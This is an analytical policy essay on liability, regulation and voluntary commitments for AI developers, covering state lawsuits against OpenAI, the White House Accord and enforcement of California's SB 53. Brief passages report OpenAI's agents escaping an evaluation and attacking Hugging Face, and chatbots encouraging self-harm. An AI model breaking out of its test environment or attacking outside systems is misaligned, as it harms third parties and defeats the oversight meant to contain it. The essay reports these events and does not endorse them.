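Developers usually know more about their models than any regulator, which favours liability. The second and third factors favour regulation, at least for the worst harms. A large cyberattack or a pandemic could cost more than any developer could pay, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices. The administrative savings from liability are also small if one accident could be catastrophic. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained.

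*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak because some companies escape suits or cannot pay in full. A modest legal minimum restrains companies that do not fear lawsuits, while liability gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to do more than the minimum.

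### When damages exceed a firm's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and $20 million of testing would remove that risk. The testing prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society.

A developer with $10 billion in assets would pay for the testing, because it would have to pay the full damages if harm occurred. A developer with $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, so a 1% chance of harm gives it an expected loss of $10 million, and it will skip testing that costs $20 million. If there is also a 50% chance that the victims never identify the developer, its expected loss falls to $5 million. Even if the victims always sue, the testing is worth its cost only to developers with more than $2 billion in assets.

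Larger damages do not give a developer more reason to take care once they exceed what it can pay. If the potential harm rises to $100 billion, the testing becomes worth ten times as much to the public, but its value to a developer with only $1 billion to lose stays the same. That developer has as much reason to prevent a $1 billion accident as an equally likely $100 billion one. Liability may therefore encourage developers to focus on frequent, moderate harms, such as bad advice from chatbots, and to neglect rare catastrophes.

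Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the potential harm is big enough. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had not even fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and argues that lawyers should now consider how its bankruptcy would work. It compares OpenAI with Johnson & Johnson, which moved its baby powder liabilities into a subsidiary that then filed for bankruptcy. Courts dismissed that bankruptcy, which suggests that a rich company cannot always escape liabilities by moving them to a poor subsidiary.

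Being judgment-proof limits deterrence but does not remove it. In a bankruptcy, shareholders would probably lose their investment and executives would probably lose their jobs, so they still have good reason to avoid a lawsuit that would bankrupt the company. But they have no extra financial reason to avoid one with damages ten times larger.

### Lawsuits against AI developers

State attorneys general threatened AI companies with liability well before they sued. In August 2025, 44 of them warned a dozen companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). That December, the Kansas attorney general told major developers to change their conduct or face civil and criminal liability, according to his office's *Kobach Confronts Big Tech's AI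 Companion Chatbots* (2025).

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging negligence, product liability and deceptive practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). On October 14, Kansas, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

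*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) explains that the eight states relied on consumer protection law, following New Mexico's case against Meta. A state can often win such a case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular person's injury, which is the hardest part of a negligence claim. But a developer can also reduce its exposure to these cases by promising less, without making its product any safer.

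Companies have changed their products during this wave of lawsuits, but the clearest changes followed harm:

- OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. This was before any state had sued, but a month after a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager whose death led to California's Adam's Law.
- In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. By then it was facing Florida's suit and many private ones, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).
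- Meta agreed in the same month to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. These were part of an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

Fear of further lawsuits may have contributed to all three. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, came two months before the eight states sued, and OpenAI could have seen more suits coming. But the earlier deaths and lawsuits would explain it equally well. A company adopting such safeguards when nobody had accused its products of hurting anyone would be better evidence of an anticipatory effect. Levy reports that Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and their response could eventually provide a test.

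The Hugging Face attack suggests that lawsuits over one danger do not necessarily make a company careful about others. OpenAI was already facing many lawsuits over its chatbot when the attack happened. A coalition of 15 states alleged in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) that OpenAI had run the test without its usual filters against high-risk hacking and had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. If the allegations are correct, the prospect of liability did not make OpenAI secure its experiments.

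### Liability shields

A liability shield is a law that protects companies from some or all lawsuits. In 2025, for example, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from certain suits over how professionals use their products if the developers publish specified information about their models.

A liability shield can reduce care before it becomes law if developers think it might pass. In the running example, the expected sanction has a present value of about $30 million, which justifies the $20 million precaution. If that sanction would come from a lawsuit, and the developer sees a 40% chance that Congress will first pass a shield covering past conduct, the expected sanction falls to $18 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it, whether or not Congress later passes the shield.

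A liability shield can cover past conduct. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss pending suits. A shield that covers only future conduct, by contrast, leaves today's decisions exposed to liability and gives a developer a reason to delay a risky release until the shield takes effect.

Some liability shields protect only companies that meet a condition. If a developer can gain full immunity by passing a $20 million set of tests, it has a strong reason to pass them, but liability gives it no reason to do more. How much the shield improves safety then depends on how good the tests are.

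The Trump administration has mostly opposed liability shields for AI companies. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee to be wary of such exemptions (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But the president's AI task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). These limits may reveal accidents that companies would otherwise hide, but they also somewhat reduce what an accident costs the company.

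### Liability for a global catastrophe

Liability faces a more basic problem if an accident could destroy the courts or kill everyone. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that private liability can deter even then. The model has two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes the whole prize. If the AGI turns out not to share its makers' goals, both players suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. Their expected payoffs are

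Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D is each player's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Each player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

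Suppose deploying an AGI costs $100 billion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion. A player will race for any prize above $125 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds about $2.6 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region.

A liability that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. In the revised draft of May 2026, Tan calculates that it must equal 2D, or $20 trillion here, to make the leader account for the harm to both players. A liability of $500 billion would raise the racing threshold only from $125 billion to $250 billion. (The formula in the December 2025 draft implies that a winner-takes-all race needs no private liability at all, which contradicts the rest of the model.)

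A penalty that nobody can impose should not deter anyone. If no court would survive the catastrophe, the expected sanction is zero, however large the damages are on paper. The revised draft accepts this objection and proposes that the leader hand over collateral to an independent custodian before deployment. The leader would lose the collateral for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong.

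The threat of losing collateral could deter developers, because an authority can seize the money while courts still exist. But this is a penalty for breaking a licensing rule, so it is closer to what Shavell calls regulation than to liability for harm. Tan's equations do not quite match the proposal, because in them the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe, whereas under the proposal anyone who deploys without a certificate loses the collateral. The proposal also needs an authority that can make the leader pay, and none exists above the United States and China, though two companies in the same country would be easier to control.

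Tan also argues that a developer cannot tell in advance whether an accident would be survivable, so fear of liability for survivable accidents should make it more careful about all of them. This is plausible when the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. But the deterrence comes only from accidents that courts could punish, so if half of the possible disasters would leave no courts, the expected penalty is half as large.

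Tan concedes that no company or government could post collateral of 2D, and that a leader might accept losing a smaller amount as the price of winning. In the example, where the prize is $2 trillion, a player certain to forfeit $500 billion still expects to be $1 trillion better off leading than following.

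## What AI developers have done while rules were pending

Researchers cannot threaten randomly chosen AI companies with a law, but they can randomly choose which managers to tell about one. Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb did this with more than a thousand managers at US companies. They describe the results in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*

Some managers read about a proposed law that would make large firms assess their own AI systems. Others read about the agency that regulates their industry, about existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination, or about a data privacy law like California's. A control group read about none of these.

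All four messages made managers rate AI safety as more important and plan to use AI in fewer business processes the following year. When the managers divided up an imaginary AI budget, three of the messages raised the share for developing an AI strategy, which averaged about 15%, by two or three percentage points. Most of the increase was taken from the shares for training staff and buying AI software. Reading about regulation also made managers want to hire more managers, but not more technical workers.

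This is weaker evidence of an anticipatory effect than it first appears. A reminder of existing laws shifted budgets about as much as news of a proposed law, so the managers may have been reacting to any mention of regulation. A better test would describe the same bill to everyone and vary its stated chance of passing.

The managers also reported only what they intended to do, and their firms use AI rather than develop it. A hospital that fears regulation can buy less AI, but a frontier developer would have to shrink its main business to cut back, so it is more likely to respond with promises, safeguards or lobbying.

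### Promises ahead of laws

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect their model weights and help people recognise AI-generated images and audio. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They therefore presented the commitments as a substitute for rules that did not exist yet. When the first companies signed up, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but Congress was not close to passing anything similar.

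At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that February, just before the summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

The threat of American regulation had fallen between the two summits. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. A company that cared only about American law could have quietly dropped its framework, but several published theirs on time. They may have done so because they had publicly promised to meet a deadline, or because no company wanted to be the only one without a framework. European regulation,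 which was still coming, may also have influenced them. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would start in August 2025, and the EU was drafting a code of practice that asked the most advanced developers for a similar document.

Companies can use that code to show that they comply with the Act, but they do not have to sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. All of them faced the same law and the same year's wait before regulators could enforce it, so an expected rule does not by itself determine how a company responds.

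In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) publicly asked Governor Newsom to have California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed the code and had recently agreed to let a federal centre evaluate its models. If Newsom had accepted, these voluntary steps would have replaced some of OpenAI's new obligations. OpenAI thus openly linked its voluntary measures to lighter legal requirements, a link that outsiders usually have to guess at.

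### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

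All 16 companies described what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to let a government institute test their models. The companies' average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

The audit measured what companies disclosed, so it cannot show whether AI developers, like the drug companies of 1993, do more where outsiders can see. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score zero, and it might have good reasons for saying nothing.

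The scoring was lenient in other ways. A company earned a point for a helpful step even if its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material.

The audit also does not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly described what the leading companies were doing anyway.

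The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on safety frameworks. Its members may have learned from each other. But they are also among the largest and most prominent AI companies, and in the credit card industry the largest issuers responded most to the threat of a law.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal requirements. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the Accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor,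 and make a committee of its board responsible for the results.

Several facts suggest that the Accord was an attempt to forestall legislation. That month, Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a federal AI safety bill, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that people close to the talks saw the bill as the only realistic chance for legislation before the midterm elections. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) then revealed that the Accord had begun with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the White House meeting. The Speaker has a lot of control over which bills the House votes on. Zuckerberg, the draft's author, runs one of the companies that a federal law would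 cover, and the final text had no penalties or timetable.

The case is still circumstantial. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was only a start, and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The threat of regulation that the Accord might have removed was also uncertain. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised on the day of the signing never to stifle the technology, and that the companies already took some of the steps in some form or had promised to.

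In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a promise this easy to abandon would not forestall regulation. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest it is more likely to work, but the effect was strongest when a whole industry took part. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the signatories agreed on in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then.

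Deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But the Accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could keep its promise for a long time without completing one.

Using an auditor may also be a way to prepare for a law. California's legislature had passed a bill on standards for AI auditors before the Accord, and Massachusetts was considering a requirement for independent audits. A developer that expects mandatory audits has reason to find an auditor early, while good ones are still available.

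### Developers that ask for rules

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted companies to be required to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into other computer systems, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The request came a month after OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), so it was at least partly a response to harm that had already happened, not purely an effect of anticipated regulation.

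OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the rule. It had begun to pay for stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal requirement would make its competitors pay for them too. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought large companies could absorb such costs more easily than their rivals.

OpenAI's stated position fits that explanation only in part. Writing for the company, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that federal safety rules should cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories and leave out start-ups. Such rules would do little to keep small companies out of the market, but they could still slow down Anthropic or Google.

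In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements may influence the governor's decision, but a company gives up little by endorsing a bill the governor was going to sign anyway. Support for a bill that is still short of votes would be better evidence that a company wants it.

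In April 2026, OpenAI also backed a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The bill would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a large sum to a political group that wants federal rules in place of separate state ones, according to a Korean article on OpenAI's change of position (Kim, 2026).

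These requests are consistent if OpenAI wants a single set of national testing and reporting rules and less exposure to lawsuits. A company would want both if it thought regulation was inevitable and hoped to shape it, or if it was sincerely worried about its technology and did not want to go bankrupt. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it appealed to Congress, so investors may also have influenced its requests.

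OpenAI's most demanding request was for limits on AI development. Lehane called for shared standards on when and how development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress in capabilities. Binding standards could burden a leading developer far more than publishing a framework does. Lehane also promised that OpenAI would slow down or stop on its own if it could not make a system safe enough, but OpenAI would decide what counted as safe enough.

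### The "anti-regulatory AI" critique

Some critics think developers' safety work helps keep binding regulation away, even when the work is good. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes this argument about model evaluations, the tests developers use to check whether a model has dangerous abilities.

In their safety frameworks, developers typically promise to add certain safeguards if a model reaches some level of ability. They describe their evaluations as rigorous, which implies that the tests will show when a model has reached that level and that voluntary promises are enough. They also describe the science of evaluation as immature, which implies that legislators should not write detailed rules yet. Yew and Judge point out that both descriptions favour self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the second description in 2024, when he wrote of SB 1047 that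 the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Developers also help fund outside research on evaluations, which makes the tests look more authoritative. Yew and Judge compare the whole strategy to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire cannot spread across it.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a test can be good enough to justify a precaution but too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge's argument concerns how safety work affects regulation, so it can be correct even if every developer is sincere. They do not claim that the safeguards are ineffective or that developers' stated reasons are false.

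AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent binding regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks for them as a way of complying with the AI Act. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a model to copy and may also have increased support for such laws, as Dana and Nadler's studies would suggest.

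This reply rebuts the claim that frameworks prevent laws, but not the claim that they make laws milder. A law that requires a company to write and follow a framework still lets the company make many of the important decisions, including how much risk is acceptable. Frameworks may have led legislators to choose this light regulation over something like SB 1047. But without a framework to copy, legislators might have passed nothing. Nobody knows which would have happened, and the critique is much stronger if the alternative was a stricter law.

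### Telling the motives apart

Fear of regulation competes with several other explanations for what developers have done, and each makes somewhat different predictions.

A developer that acts from conviction should make sacrifices that no law would require. Two decisions by OpenAI offer some evidence of this. In August 2026 it paused part of its internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger security, and in late September it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Both decisions delayed products that the company could have used or sold. But they also came within three months of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful to courts, legislators and investors.

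Researchers could learn more about developers' motives by comparing the precautions a pending bill would require with equally useful ones it leaves out. A developer with strong convictions would probably work on both, while one mainly preparing for the law would probably concentrate on what the bill requires.

Customer demand gives developers a reason to prevent failures that affect customers, such as data leaks. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the model to make a weapon, so if a developer spends heavily on those safeguards, customer demand is probably not the main reason.

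Pressure from staff should affect precautions visible to employees but not to the public, such as security around unreleased models, though there is little public evidence either way. A company's internal records might show whether it added safeguards after researchers complained or resigned.

Companies probably copied their rivals, which would explain some of the increase from three safety frameworks to a dozen. If that were the only reason, they would likely also adopt rivals' safeguards in areas where no legislature is considering a rule. If they copied only the practices that appeared in bills, anticipated regulation would be the better explanation.

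A sudden change in a bill's prospects would be the most direct test of whether the threat of regulation matters. Lemoine used the collapse of the US climate bill in this way. If an AI bill failed just as suddenly, and safety budgets and testing time then fell at the companies it would have covered but not at others, the threat of the bill had probably kept those budgets and testing times higher. Developers do not publish this information, though lawsuits may make some of it public.

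The Accord could provide a simpler comparison. Microsoft and Amazon face many of the same state laws and customers as the six signatories, but they have not promised to hire an auditor by December 31. If they hire one just as quickly, the Accord probably made little difference. If only the signatories do, the promise probably had some effect, although companies that already planned to hire an auditor would also have been more willing to sign. To account for that, each signatory would have to disclose which of the four layers it already had in September 2026. After their audit of the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues similarly recommended that companies report what they have done to keep a promise and what they would have done without it.

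## Vetoes, revocations and preemption fights as signals to developers

A developer has to infer p, the chance that a rule becomes law, from vetoes, votes, court rulings and elections. In the running example, the $20 million precaution is worth buying only if p is above one in three. Suppose the developer thinks the governor has a one-in-three chance of signing the testing bill, and that if he vetoes it, a similar bill has a one-in-four chance of passing later. Then p is 50%, and the expected sanction is about $30 million. A veto would halve p to 25% and cut the expected sanction to about $15 million, so the developer would cancel the tests. A signature would raise the expected sanction to about $60 million.

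How much an event changes p depends on how surprising it is. If the developer had been almost sure of the veto, p would already have been close to 25%, and the veto would have barely changed it. p does not fall to zero after a veto, because legislators can try again.

Developers have had many such signals since 2024, and they point in different directions.

| Date | Event | Likely effect on a developer's forecast |
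|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Strict state laws look less likely |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes President Biden's AI order | Federal rules look less likely |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws | State laws look more likely to survive |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Disclosure duties become certain in one large state |
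| December 2025 | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws, and New York enacts the RAISE Act | Mixed |
| June 2026 | A draft federal bill would displace some state laws for three years | State rules look less secure, federal ones more likely |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, and the EU delays part of its AI Act | Audits become likelier, and some European duties move further away |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Federal rules look more likely |

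### Strict bills and their milder successors

SB 1047 would have made frontier developers determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations.

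Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, but he also said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A developer could reasonably have concluded that a law like SB 1047 had become unlikely but that a milder one was still coming. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement.

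The change also reduced S, the size of the sanction. If the computing power for a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

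Illinois then adopted one of the requirements that California had dropped. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. SB 1047's audits would have started in 2026, so a developer that stopped preparing for them after the veto had about two more years before audits became mandatory. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

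These laws suggest that a developer needs a separate probability, p, for each kind of rule. Since 2024, a duty to publish safety policies and report serious incidents has turned out to be likely. Audit requirements have taken longer to arrive, and none of the three states requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised to do so during the campaign, so developers probably learned more from the election than from the revocation. A new president can cancel an executive order in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in each house of the legislature and usually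 a president's or governor's signature.

Federal politicians then tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates senators' opposition to the ban, since Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

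The vote still mattered, because a single federal law can undo the work of many legislatures. Suppose three states each have a 30% chance of passing the rule in the running example, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66%

If Congress has a 50% chance of displacing all three laws without replacing them, p falls to about 33% and the expected sanction to just under $20 million, which is not quite enough to justify the precaution. If a lopsided vote against preemption cuts that chance to 10%, p rises to 59% and the expected sanction to about $35 million. The defeat of a preemption proposal can therefore make the precaution worth buying again, even if no state has passed a law. The example somewhat overstates the threat from the states, because legislatures watch each other and a bill's failure in one makes failure in the others more likely.

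Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework at almost the same time, so it, at least, had not stopped preparing because of the order.

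A company can also challenge a state law itself. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their generative AI training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. The legal scholar Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and posted their summaries. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. A lawsuit like this could free a company from a duty altogether, but an early defeat gives other developers reason to think similar laws may survive.

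In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that combined federal preemption with new federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

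This draft included preemption, but it also required large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does. Its penalties reached $1 million per day, so a violation lasting 100 days could cost $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if California treated it as a single violation. The bill could therefore have given developers a stronger incentive to take care while reducing the number of governments able to write new rules. Safety groups objected mainly to that reduction. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum.

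Preemption of this kind would also leave general consumer and privacy laws in place. Developers would still have to consider these laws even if Congress displaced every state law that specifically regulates AI development. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of state attorneys general who argued that OpenAI may have broken such laws when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

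The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months without repealing any of them, which lengthened T, the wait until a sanction. In the running example, a delay that long lowers the expected sanction only from $30 million to about $26.5 million, and the precaution is still worth its cost. A delay weakens the incentive more if developers conclude that another will follow. The EU's delay had little direct effect on frontier developers because it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

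### SB 53 as a test of enforcement

Once a law takes effect, p is 100% and developers focus instead on q, the chance that someone enforces it. SB 53 has provided the first evidence on this for a US frontier safety law.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses such risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and governs its own use of its models. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) adds that the developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.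 Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties.

A $1 million penalty is small for these companies. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum to count as "large", takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The penalty alone would not justify the $20 million precaution in the running example unless the developer expected to pay it at least 20 times. SB 53 probably influences developers more through embarrassment and the evidence it creates for other lawsuits than through its fines.

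The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under the law in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with that rating, and OpenAI had released this one without them.

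*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear.

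In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. OpenAI had published a new framework for the law in May, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

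This accusation is easier to judge than the first, because anyone can check whether a report contains a risk tier. OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by promising less, which is a weakness of a law that lets companies write their own rules. Developers watching this dispute may assign the tiers they promised, or remove the promise from their next framework.

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so its silence is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks the state is equally likely to be strict, penalising 80% of violations within ten months, or lax, penalising 10%, so that its estimate of q is 45%. If ten months then pass without a penalty for an obvious violation, the developer should lower its estimate to about 23%. If the conduct had only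 a 50% chance of being a violation, the estimate should fall to about 37%. The February complaint was about disputed wording, so the lack of a penalty is weaker evidence about California's willingness to enforce the law than it would be after a clear violation.

The attack on Hugging Face revealed a different weakness, which is that q is zero for conduct outside a law's definitions, however determined the attorney general is. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, but a state official told legislators in August that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Mission Local explains that the reporting rules cover a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and these agents had escaped from an evaluation. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

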